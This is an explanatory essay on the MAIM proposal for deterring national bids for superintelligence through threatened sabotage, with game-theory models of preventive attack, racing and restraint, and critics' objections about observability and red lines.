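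Recursion is a better red line than "artificial general intelligence", a term that people define in many ways. Hendrycks and Khoja call such a threshold vacuous. They also think recursion would give rivals time to act, since in most projections they know of, superintelligence arrives months or years after recursion starts. If the gap were days or weeks, as one critic expects, they would want states to choose an earlier line.

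Still, research could move from AI-assisted to fully autonomous without anyone announcing it. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI speeding up its own development are arguably visible already, because AI engineers now rely so much on coding agents. A laboratory might keep a few people who approve nearly everything the AI suggests. Its government could say that humans were still in charge, and a rival government could reasonably disagree.

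Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without stating how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed willing to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with a vague line and clarify it through talks. If talks fail, a state could use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far.

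### The ladder from spying to war

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible responses from least to most hostile on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage. A government has to learn what a rival is building before it can decide whether to interfere. Hendrycks thinks China would find it easy to spy on the United States, which he called "basically an open book" on AI.

The next rung is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders interfere with a training run so that the finished model performs badly. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developers may blame their own mistakes. The paper cites Stuxnet as a precedent. This computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel.

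If quiet methods fail, a state could move to an overt cyberattack, for example on a data centre's power or cooling. This would do more immediate damage, but the victim would know it had been attacked. The next step is a physical strike on the data centre. Hendrycks said he thought such strikes would be "pretty needless", since cheaper and less hostile methods could stop a project. In the final step, states threaten or attack each other's assets outside AI.

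*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar ladder under the name "Threat of Sabotage". This ladder also includes attacks on AI chip supply chains, which would affect every developer that relies on them. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise believe that a powerful state could block those supply chains for months or years.

Not every country could use every rung of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja name Russia as a country with a weak AI industry that might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Low rungs therefore reduce one risk, because a government that can stop a project quietly has less reason to start a war over it.

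### Why not bury the data centres?

A reader of Hendrycks's LessWrong post objected that any country that knew about the ladder and wanted to reach superintelligence first would put its data centre deep underground and disconnect it from the internet.

The paper estimates that building underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal data centre, and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. New Carlisle, the largest AI site by power capacity, has cost about $39 billion so far. The delay is probably the bigger problem, because a country that built underground could fall far behind one that built above ground. If a normal site takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site was doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would double almost seven times during the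 four extra years that a six-year build would take.

Burying a data center would also leave rivals most of the options on the escalation ladder. The site would still need power, and it would have to get rid of as much heat as a small city produces. Insiders could still tamper with the work. Rivals would have years to notice the construction and interfere with it, or to threaten something else that the country building it valued.

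Better computer security has similar drawbacks, according to Hendrycks. To keep out a determined superpower, an American AI company might have to dismiss its Chinese researchers, who he says make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers, and get security clearances for everyone else. He thinks this would take years and badly weaken the company. In a LessWrong post, he recommends security strong enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, without trying to stop a superpower.

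The risk in this advice is that foreign agents who can sabotage a company can also steal from it, and a stolen model would help a rival catch up. Hendrycks accepts some of that risk because he thinks perfect secrecy would make each side more afraid of what the other was doing.

### Keeping the standoff stable

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critique published by AI Frontiers, summarises MAIM as a standoff that emerges naturally but needs maintenance. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to prevent misunderstandings and keep any attack small.

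Under the proposal, each government should tell the others which actions it would respond to and how. Otherwise, a country whose data centre lost power might mistake limited sabotage for the start of a general war. The proposal also calls for states to develop better cyber weapons against AI projects, so that they have an option between doing nothing and firing missiles.

Governments should have the largest data centres built far from cities. Hendrycks compares this with city avoidance, a Cold War idea under which nuclear powers aimed at each other's military bases rather than their cities. Power supply matters too, because disabling a power station that also serves a city would hurt its residents. Companies haven't followed this advice consistently. Colossus 2, the site with the most computing capacity, is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people.

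**No hardening.** States should agree not to fortify their AI projects against one another, on the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's limit on missile defences. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival fortified its project after refusing to negotiate and ignoring smaller acts of sabotage, others would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. But a company may also build strong defences to keep out thieves, so hardening would be an ambiguous warning without other evidence.

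**Transparency.** Most large data centres run ordinary services, such as chatbots, and nobody gains from attacking those by mistake. The authors want states to let rivals see enough to identify them. They expect the threat of sabotage to push governments to accept inspection, because refusing it makes an attack on their data centres more likely. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which the United States, Russia and other members let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory.

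A human inspector who read a developer's code might leave with its secrets. An AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the project complied, an output that Hendrycks's post describes as a single bit. Both governments would still need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector. The paper calls AI inspection speculative.

States could go further and install a **joint off-switch** that more than one of them could use to shut down a dangerous project. A government worried about a rival's training run could then stop it without hacking into the data centre or bombing it. Each government would have to accept that a rival could interrupt research that the government itself considered harmless. Governments would have to accept this under MAIM without a switch too, but an agreed mechanism would do less damage and be harder to mistake for an act of war.

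Deterrence by threatened sabotage assumes that a few rational governments control the dangerous AI projects. A terrorist group with enough chips might not care about escalation. The paper therefore also recommends that governments track advanced chips, prevent smuggling and inspect data centres. Hendrycks says these controls are mainly for keeping chips from terrorists and rogue states, and that powerful countries have an interest in one another's success at this. The United States, for example, wants Russia to know where Russian uranium and plutonium are.

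### How MAIM differs from MAD

Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD. In both cases, rivals are safer because each remains vulnerable, but the threats work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act it should deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| Response | Destroy the attacker's country | Disable the AI project |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
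| What the deterring state needs | Nuclear forces that survive a first strike | Knowledge of the project and a way to disrupt it |
| Need to identify the culprit | The victim must know whom to strike | A saboteur can stay anonymous |
| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years |

MAD is deterrence by punishment, but MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because sabotage stops the project from achieving its purpose. The would-be monopolist loses its investment, but its cities are not destroyed. Critics have asked whether that loss is large enough to deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that isn't deterred, because that state would have to divert money from research to protection.

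Sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would be preventive, because it would target a project that might produce a decisive weapon months later. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, uses the word "preventive", though MAIM has also been called "preemption". Such sabotage would be closer to Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor than to nuclear retaliation.

An earlier proposal was closer to MAD. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Under that plan, the threat of retaliation would protect data centres, whereas MAIM requires them to stay exposed. The two plans are hard to combine. If China believed that the United States would answer any sabotage with a devastating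 attack, it would be less willing to sabotage an American project, and the United States would have less reason to restrain that project.

Hendrycks and colleagues intend MAIM to be shorter-lived than nuclear deterrence, which has lasted for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to prevent a dangerous race "for some years", until states can check one another's compliance more reliably. In the meantime, Hendrycks expects countries to keep competing in robotics, drones and chip manufacturing. The paper leaves open the possibility of a later intelligence recursion, under close supervision and without the pressure of a race. Hendrycks said that other states might accept such a project if several countries ran it together or its owner clearly shared the benefits.

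### Does MAIM already exist?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim both that the leading AI powers are already in this standoff and that they should maintain it. Either claim could be true without the other. Governments might already be ready to sabotage each other's projects when they shouldn't be, or the standoff might be a good idea that nobody has put into practice.

The paper is inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. The abstract says that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. The executive summary says they are "already approaching" something like MAD, and the FAQ says only that such a condition "may soon exist". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also says only that a regime of this kind "may be a default".

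The cautious versions of the argument are more convincing. In March 2025 powerful states could probably have disrupted an American AI project, but deterrence also requires the Americans to expect disruption. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China was already discussing such things. By September, he and Khoja were calling the default "unstructured preemption", in which states attack when they are frightened enough, without an agreed escalation ladder or much warning. They presented MAIM's measures as a way to turn this into a more stable form of deterrence.

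One LessWrong commenter who admired the paper complained that it kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable. Varun Krovi, an ally of the authors at the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, has promoted it as a plan, saying that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". A standoff could arise by itself and still need governments to manage it, as nuclear deterrence needed treaties and hotlines. But evidence that states can sabotage data centres supports only the prediction that a standoff will arise, not the claim that the world would be safer if states prepared for sabotage.

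In the same list of questions, the authors answer "No" when asked whether they advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They want the threat to make attacks unnecessary, but they recommend that states develop the means to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs designing their successors without human help.

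## What does game theory say about striking first, racing and holding back?

Even a government with good reason to disrupt a rival's AI project might not gain from doing so. Political scientists have long studied versions of this problem using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game theorist lists the players and their options, gives each outcome a number for how much each player would like it (a payoff), and looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

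Some of these models are about attacking a rival that is growing stronger. Others are about racing to build AI before the rival does, and do not include attacks. Writers on AI confusingly use "preemption" for both.

### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers, which political scientists call a commitment problem, is that a state gaining power can't bind itself not to use that power later. Suppose China expected the United States to have superintelligence in two years. The American president could promise not to use it to coerce China, and might mean it. But once the United States had it, nobody could make a later president keep the promise, so China might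 prefer to fight while it still had a good chance of winning.

This argument holds even if China doesn't expect an American attack. Fearon says that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. The argument also holds even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

Fearon's example is July 1914. German leaders thought Russian military power was growing dangerously fast. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and put the survival of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, at risk. Germany couldn't have trusted a Russian promise to hold back there, because Russia would have had good reason to break it later. Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk such a war.

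### The condition for a preventive attack

Fearon imagines two states that divide something every year, such as influence over a region. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins the war decides the division for ever. The declining state gains by attacking at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where

- p₁ is the probability that the rising state would win a war now
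- p₂ is the probability that it would win from next year on, once it is stronger
- δ (delta) is the discount factor, so if δ is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit today
- c is what the war would cost the declining state, in years' worth of the stakes.

Fearon's condition comes from comparing what the declining state can expect from attacking now with what it can expect from waiting. Attacking is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c, which is its chance of winning times the value of holding all the stakes for ever, minus the cost of the war. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most all of this year's stakes, worth 1. From next year the rising state will demand a share of p₂ + c(1 − δ), the largest the declining state will accept rather than fight. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − δc. Attacking is better when it is worth more than this, and that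 inequality simplifies to the condition.

Suppose the two states are evenly matched today (p₁ = 0.5), the rising state will have a 90% chance of winning a war from next year on (p₂ = 0.9), and δ is 0.9. The left side is then 0.81 − 0.5, or 0.31, and the right side is 0.01c. By this formula alone, an attack would be justified at any cost below 31 years' worth of the stakes.

That can't be right, because at this discount factor, holding everything in dispute for ever is worth only ten times as much as holding it for one year. The formula holds only if the rising state's later demand is no more than the whole of the stakes, which here means a war cost of one or less. If war would cost the declining state more than that, the rising state can take everything from next year on. The declining state can then either keep everything for one year, worth 1, or attack for an even chance of keeping everything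 for ever, worth 5 − c after subtracting the cost of war, c. It gains by attacking only if the war would cost less than four years' worth of the stakes.

Once the power shift is large enough, making it larger doesn't change the limit. If the rising state's chance of winning went from 50% to only 60%, the limit would still be four, because a state that would lose too much by fighting has little to bargain with, even against a slightly stronger rival. If the chance rose to only 55%, even an attack that did the attacker no harm wouldn't be worthwhile, since a generous offer this year would make up for the later losses. These cut-offs depend on the discount factor and on Fearon's assumption that the rising state makes all the proposals.

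### Cheap sabotage and nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons make most preventive attacks too risky to be worthwhile. Suppose the declining state would lose 100 years' worth of the stakes in a nuclear war, ten times the most it could win. A 4% risk of nuclear war would then cancel the whole gain from attacking, before counting any other losses.

A state loses far less by covert sabotage, but it also gains less, because sabotage delays a rival's project without settling how the two states divide the stakes. Suppose they split the stakes evenly today, and the rising state will take everything once it has its new AI. A year's delay is then worth 0.45 to the declining state, which is half of one year's stakes, discounted by 10%. If the declining state loses 0.1 by launching a cyberattack, the attack is worthwhile as long as it has a better than 22% chance of working. But even if it was certain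 to work, a 0.35% risk of nuclear war would wipe out the gain.

With these illustrative numbers, sabotage is attractive only if both sides are confident it will stay limited. Physical strikes are harder to keep limited. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

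A state may also strike first because it expects to do better as the attacker than as the defender, whichever side is rising. Fearon compares this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight it out, but who would each like best to shoot the other in the back. In a single dispute, no peaceful settlement can hold if

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

where p_f is one state's chance of winning if it strikes first, p_s is its chance if it strikes second, and the right side is the two states' combined costs of war as a share of the stakes. If striking first raised a state's chance from 30% to 80%, for example, peace would break down whenever the combined costs came to less than half of what was at stake. Fearon doubts that this has ever caused a war by itself, even in 1914, when European leaders had extreme ideas about the advantage of moving first. He thinks it makes other disputes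 harder to settle. Under MAIM, states would leave their data centres exposed to one another. If their armed forces also came to depend on those data centres, each side would have more to gain by striking first.

A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by giving up part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, a practice diplomats called compensation. A country with a lead in AI could likewise share access to its models or accept a cap on its compute. Either step, if a rival could verify it, would reassure that rival more than a promise about how the country meant to use its AI.

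### Could AI shift the balance of power that far?

Many people who want to win the AI race expect the winner to get a decisive strategic advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the term, an advantage big enough for "complete world domination". They point out that the belief in such an advantage, which motivates racing, also gives rivals a reason to go to war, especially if the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate them.

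Fearon explains in the Perry World House collection why he expects nuclear deterrents to survive even a superintelligence. To escape the threat of retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack or stop nearly all of those the rival launched.

A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same moment. That would take thousands of steps, and nobody can rehearse them against the real target. If 1,000 steps had to succeed and each independently had a 99.9% chance, the attack would work about 37% of the time. The defender can also make the attack harder by adding decoys. Fearon notes that if AI made it possible to see through the oceans, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

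He thinks defending against a nuclear attack would be even harder. Missiles can change course at random, and bombs don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate government could also smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's cities in advance, much as traffickers do with drugs.

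Fearon's favourite example is North Korea. Its economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China or South Korea, but none of them can safely invade it. An economic boom driven by AI would not change that. He says nuclear weapons turned conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

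If he is right, AI would barely raise p₂ in a dispute over a state's survival, and the main reason for a preventive attack would disappear. But he accepts that AI could help a state seize less vital territory, and that China could use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. An AI that could remove every intruder from its owner's networks while shutting down the enemy's networks might also help greatly in a conventional war, at least for a while.

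Fearon's argument is convincing about conquest but weaker about timing. Moving submarines or building new torpedoes takes years, and a government that expected a rival to leap ahead in months might not trust its countermeasures to be ready. He acknowledges that the scramble to restore a weakened deterrent could itself be dangerous. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten people. So a government that fears a rival will lose control of its AI still has a reason to attack, even if nuclear deterrence is perfectly secure.

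A government could also attack out of mistaken fear, as Karl Mueller warns in the same collection. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), predicts that China will follow American AI development closely enough for its beliefs to be roughly accurate. But it also says that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China might see no reason to act until very late.

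Each side could also misjudge who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two states might go to war both expecting to win. Fearon's 1995 article describes a similar case from 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence, but they couldn't prove their strength without giving away their plans. A country with a secret breakthrough in AI would have the same problem.

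### Preventive attacks in practice

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND study, sets out the variables that raise or lower the pressure for a preventive attack and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The study covers attacks by states that want to secure the benefits of AGI for themselves as well as by states that want to deny them to a rival, so the country in the lead might also attack.

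Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summed up their answer on whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, thought this created a dilemma for people who work on AI policy, because persuading governments that AI will change the world may make war more likely, but keeping quiet will leave governments unprepared. He doubted that telling officials everything was obviously right, though most people would immediately say it was.

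Past decisions about nuclear programmes fit Fearon's condition fairly well. Israel risked little when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then put much more effort into enriching uranium in secret, and historians still argue over whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer.

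Stuxnet did its makers even less harm, because Iran did not respond with military force. It replaced about 1,000 wrecked centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon mentions Stuxnet as the kind of cyberattack that could disable a rival's weapons, but he expects most such attacks to have only temporary effects.

The United States made the opposite choice about China. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the Chinese nuclear programme, and Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study later concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In Fearon's terms, the officials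 thought p₂ was too close to p₁ and c too high.

None of these targets had a working nuclear weapon at the time. The United States and China both have hundreds or thousands, so the successful raids are weak evidence of whether either would attack the other's data centres. The American decision of 1964 is the closer precedent, and the threat of retaliation is far greater now.

### Racing to deploy first

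A government that worries about a rival's AI can also try to finish its own first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before the rival does, and his model includes no military strikes.

Tan compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. A state that is thinking about a first strike would gain V if the strike disarmed its enemy and lose D if the enemy retaliated, and it must spend I on the attack either way. If the strike works with probability π, its expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I. Holding back is worth zero, because the peace continues. Striking pays only if V is greater than

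V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 0.9, the prize has to be worth at least 12.2 to justify a strike. As expected under deterrence by punishment, this threshold rises to 112 if retaliation is ten times as destructive, and to 910 if D stays at 100 but the strike has only a 10% chance of working.

In the AI race, V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that the first AGI is safe, and D is the cost to each state of a global catastrophe if it isn't. In the simplest case, the winner gets all the benefits. The two payoffs are then

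- for deploying first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for waiting while the rival deploys, −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them, even if D is 1,000 or a million. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, which is about 1.1 with the same numbers as before.

Suppose AGI is worth 5. Deploying first gives a payoff of 4.5 − 10 − 1, or −6.5, and letting the rival deploy gives −10. Each state would deploy to avoid the larger loss, although both would get zero if neither did. Tan calls the range of AGI values for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 1.1 to 12.2, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

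The incentive to deploy first is stronger if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If a government thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 10. It would want to deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing, because it would expect to lose 11 by deploying and 20 by waiting. Tan sees this reasoning in the founders of the leading AI companies, several of whom have said they joined the race because they would be more careful than the others.

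One of his remedies is to guarantee the loser a share S of the benefits, which raises the threshold for deploying first to I/((1 − 2S)π). With the numbers above, the loser would need about 48% of the benefits to eliminate the suicide region completely. Fearon's commitment problem also returns, because a winner with a decisive advantage could stop sharing.

The cancellation that Tan presents as a difference between AI and nuclear weapons comes from his assumptions about the rival. He assumes that a state that waits gets peace in the nuclear standoff but a rival's AGI in the AI race. If waiting in the AI race stopped the rival from deploying, it would be worth zero and the threshold would be 12.2, as in the nuclear case. Likewise, for a general who was sure that enemy missiles were about to launch, much of the harm of nuclear war would cancel out.

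Tan defends his model on the grounds that it starts when the race is already under way. That may describe the last few weeks before two rivals deploy, but it is much less convincing years earlier, when a government's choices can still change its rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty implausible.

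### When restraint is in a state's own interest

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this earlier choice. Two countries each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate and take less care. One of them is certain to get AGI first. That country receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

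Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the extra danger is small (c = 1) and when it is large (c = 5).

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | Normal pace | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates | Normal pace | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| Normal pace | Accelerates | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5 | 1 |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, though they would get 6 each if both kept to a normal pace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 5, each country does best to match its rival's pace, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable. This makes it a coordination game.

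The change happens where (0.5 − x)(A − B) equals c, at 2.4 in this example. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Abraham and colleagues conclude that both countries will race if both think this gain is larger than the danger that accelerating creates.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game, in which the countries choose again each round and AGI may or may not arrive. A country that cheats can expect its rival to accelerate in every later round. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and slower development is more profitable in the meantime than a race, this threat can keep both countries at a normal pace even in a prisoner's dilemma. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating, so restraint becomes harder to maintain when it matters most. The threat also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated,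 which is why they put so much weight on verification.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would gain from a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes no risk. The authors measure the cost of losing control, C, against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. If the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

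- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A government that believed losing control would mean human extinction would presumably put C well above 8.9. More technical uncertainty also makes pausing more attractive. Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

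A large lead makes agreement harder. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both took equal care, and C is 2. The leader would pause even if its rival didn't, but the trailing state would race even if the leader paused, because that would be its only good chance to catch up. The trailing state would join a mutual pause only if C were above about 3.6. An American lead might therefore make it easier for the United States to be careful but harder to get China to sign a treaty.

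Roussel and colleagues cite experts' warnings, polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people now see a higher C. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe. The institute campaigns for a ban and employs two of the paper's seven authors. Polls like this show what the public fears, but not how heavily a president would weigh that fear against the prospect of China winning.

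A bigger problem with the result for high values of C is that a state in this model can win the race while "pausing". When one state races and an equally capable rival pauses, the pausing state still builds superintelligence first about 18% of the time, and builds it safely. Pausing therefore reduces the risk even if the rival carries on. That is a reasonable model of careful development, but a real moratorium would mean stopping. A state that stopped would face the 15% risk from its rival's project. C would cancel out, and racing would always be the better response to a racing rival, as in Tan's model. Both states might still keep to a complete halt, but C would have to be above about 5.7 to make up for neither getting superintelligence.

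### Changing what the rival expects

Tan and Abraham and colleagues disagree less than they seem to, because Tan's model covers only the last two rows of the table, where the rival accelerates. In those rows, c is subtracted from the country's payoff whatever it does, so c has no effect on its choice. Any hope for restraint is in the other rows, where the rival holds back, and it depends on each country believing that the other will hold back too.

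Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, which might lead the United States to race. But they argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI. On their view, a state that understood this would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did.

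If trust were the only problem, talking might solve it. Fearon wrote in 1995 that it was "farfetched" to think two states would struggle to cooperate if they only needed to coordinate. But the states might disagree about how dangerous the race is. Suppose American leaders think the danger, c, is 1 and Chinese leaders think it is 5. The Americans accelerate whatever China does, and China, seeing this, accelerates as well, so one government's optimism about the danger is enough to start a race.

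Unlike a shared catastrophe, a penalty that falls only on the country that accelerates doesn't cancel out. In the table's example, accelerating improves a country's prospects by 2.4 before any penalty. An expected penalty above 2.4 would therefore make a normal pace the better choice whatever the rival did. Tan proposes legal liability for this purpose, though no court could easily enforce it against a superpower. Threatened sabotage under MAIM could have the same effect if the damage were confined to the country that accelerated. A wider war would hurt both countries, so fear of it would work more like c and would do little to restrain a government that already expected its rival to race.

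## Would the threat of sabotage hold rivals back?

A government will give up a bid for superintelligence only if it thinks its rivals would notice the project in time and could stop it. Critics of MAIM doubt both, and they also fear that a rival would attack the wrong project and start a war. Most of the criticism appeared within a few months of the original proposal in March 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered much of it that September. Since then, two of the critics have proposed strategies that would protect AI projects from attack instead of leaving them exposed.

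*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney of IAPS, lists seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. For instance, a nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and tell who did it, whereas AI development is gradual and partly secret. Hendrycks and Khoja say nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They are right, but this difference makes some of the requirements stricter, because a saboteur has to act on a forecast, while a country with missile submarines can wait until it is sure that an attack has happened.

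### What rivals can see

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, that a rival's AI progress is hard to observe. A government can count a rival's data centres and estimate how many chips it has, but this won't show whether the rival has found a better algorithm, a new model architecture or a way to learn more from less data. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

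Arnold also worries that progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. They would have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories develop leading models, some at several sites. The spying that MAIM requires could itself cause a crisis, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence can also steal the means of getting there. Governments would respond with more secrecy and some deception. He suggests China might put out false information to look further behind than it is.

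A government could therefore attack too early or too late. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, decide that it is pulling ahead and order sabotage, but China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new architecture and China gets superintelligence first.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one in twenty of a country's largest AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and a rival's intelligence agencies judge 90% of projects correctly. Out of 100 projects, they would flag an average of 4.5 of the five dangerous ones and 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. Waiting for better evidence would help, but a government that thought a missed warning would be fatal might not wait. Arnold fears that such a government would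 also worry about being attacked. If American leaders thought China believed the United States was close to superintelligence, they would expect sabotage and might strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. Their remedy is inspection, which they expect governments to accept under the threat of sabotage. David Abecassis works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he had already called this argument circular. A state can't threaten a dangerous project until it knows which project is dangerous, and it needs the inspections to find out. It would instead have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to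 AI, which he thinks would be unprecedented.

Spies can supply some of the first evidence, so the argument isn't completely circular, but they would supply more of it to China than to the United States. Arnold describes security at American laboratories as "shockingly lax" and thinks Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by releasing their models openly. China could therefore aim its threats better. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, but Arnold's objection still applies until both sides let inspectors in.

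### Would a recursion leave time to act?

Three of Abecassis's seven conditions for deterrence concern the red line. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. He thinks that intelligence recursion, the line Hendrycks and Khoja prefer, is the latest point at which anyone could react. An AI that writes ordinary software one week could be designing its successor the next, on the same chips. A developer could also use what strategists call salami slicing, handing its research over to AI a little at a time so that no single step seemed worth a crisis.

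He also finds problems with earlier lines. A model that gets better at programming will probably get better at AI research too, so a line based on research ability would cover much ordinary development. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know even less. Developers also keep improving a model after training by giving it better tools.

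Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years, and that a threat can work even if its exact trigger is vague. Many laws require "reasonable" behavior without defining the word, and people still obey them. Delaney's later IAPS review of the debate gives the example of NATO countries, which have no exact rule for when they would shoot down a Russian jet or drone. Russia would probably send more of them if it knew they wouldn't be shot down.

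In these examples, though, the other side can see what happened. Radar operators can see a jet, and a court can hear evidence about whether somebody was careless. But a laboratory could start a recursion without anyone outside noticing, and a clearer definition wouldn't change that.

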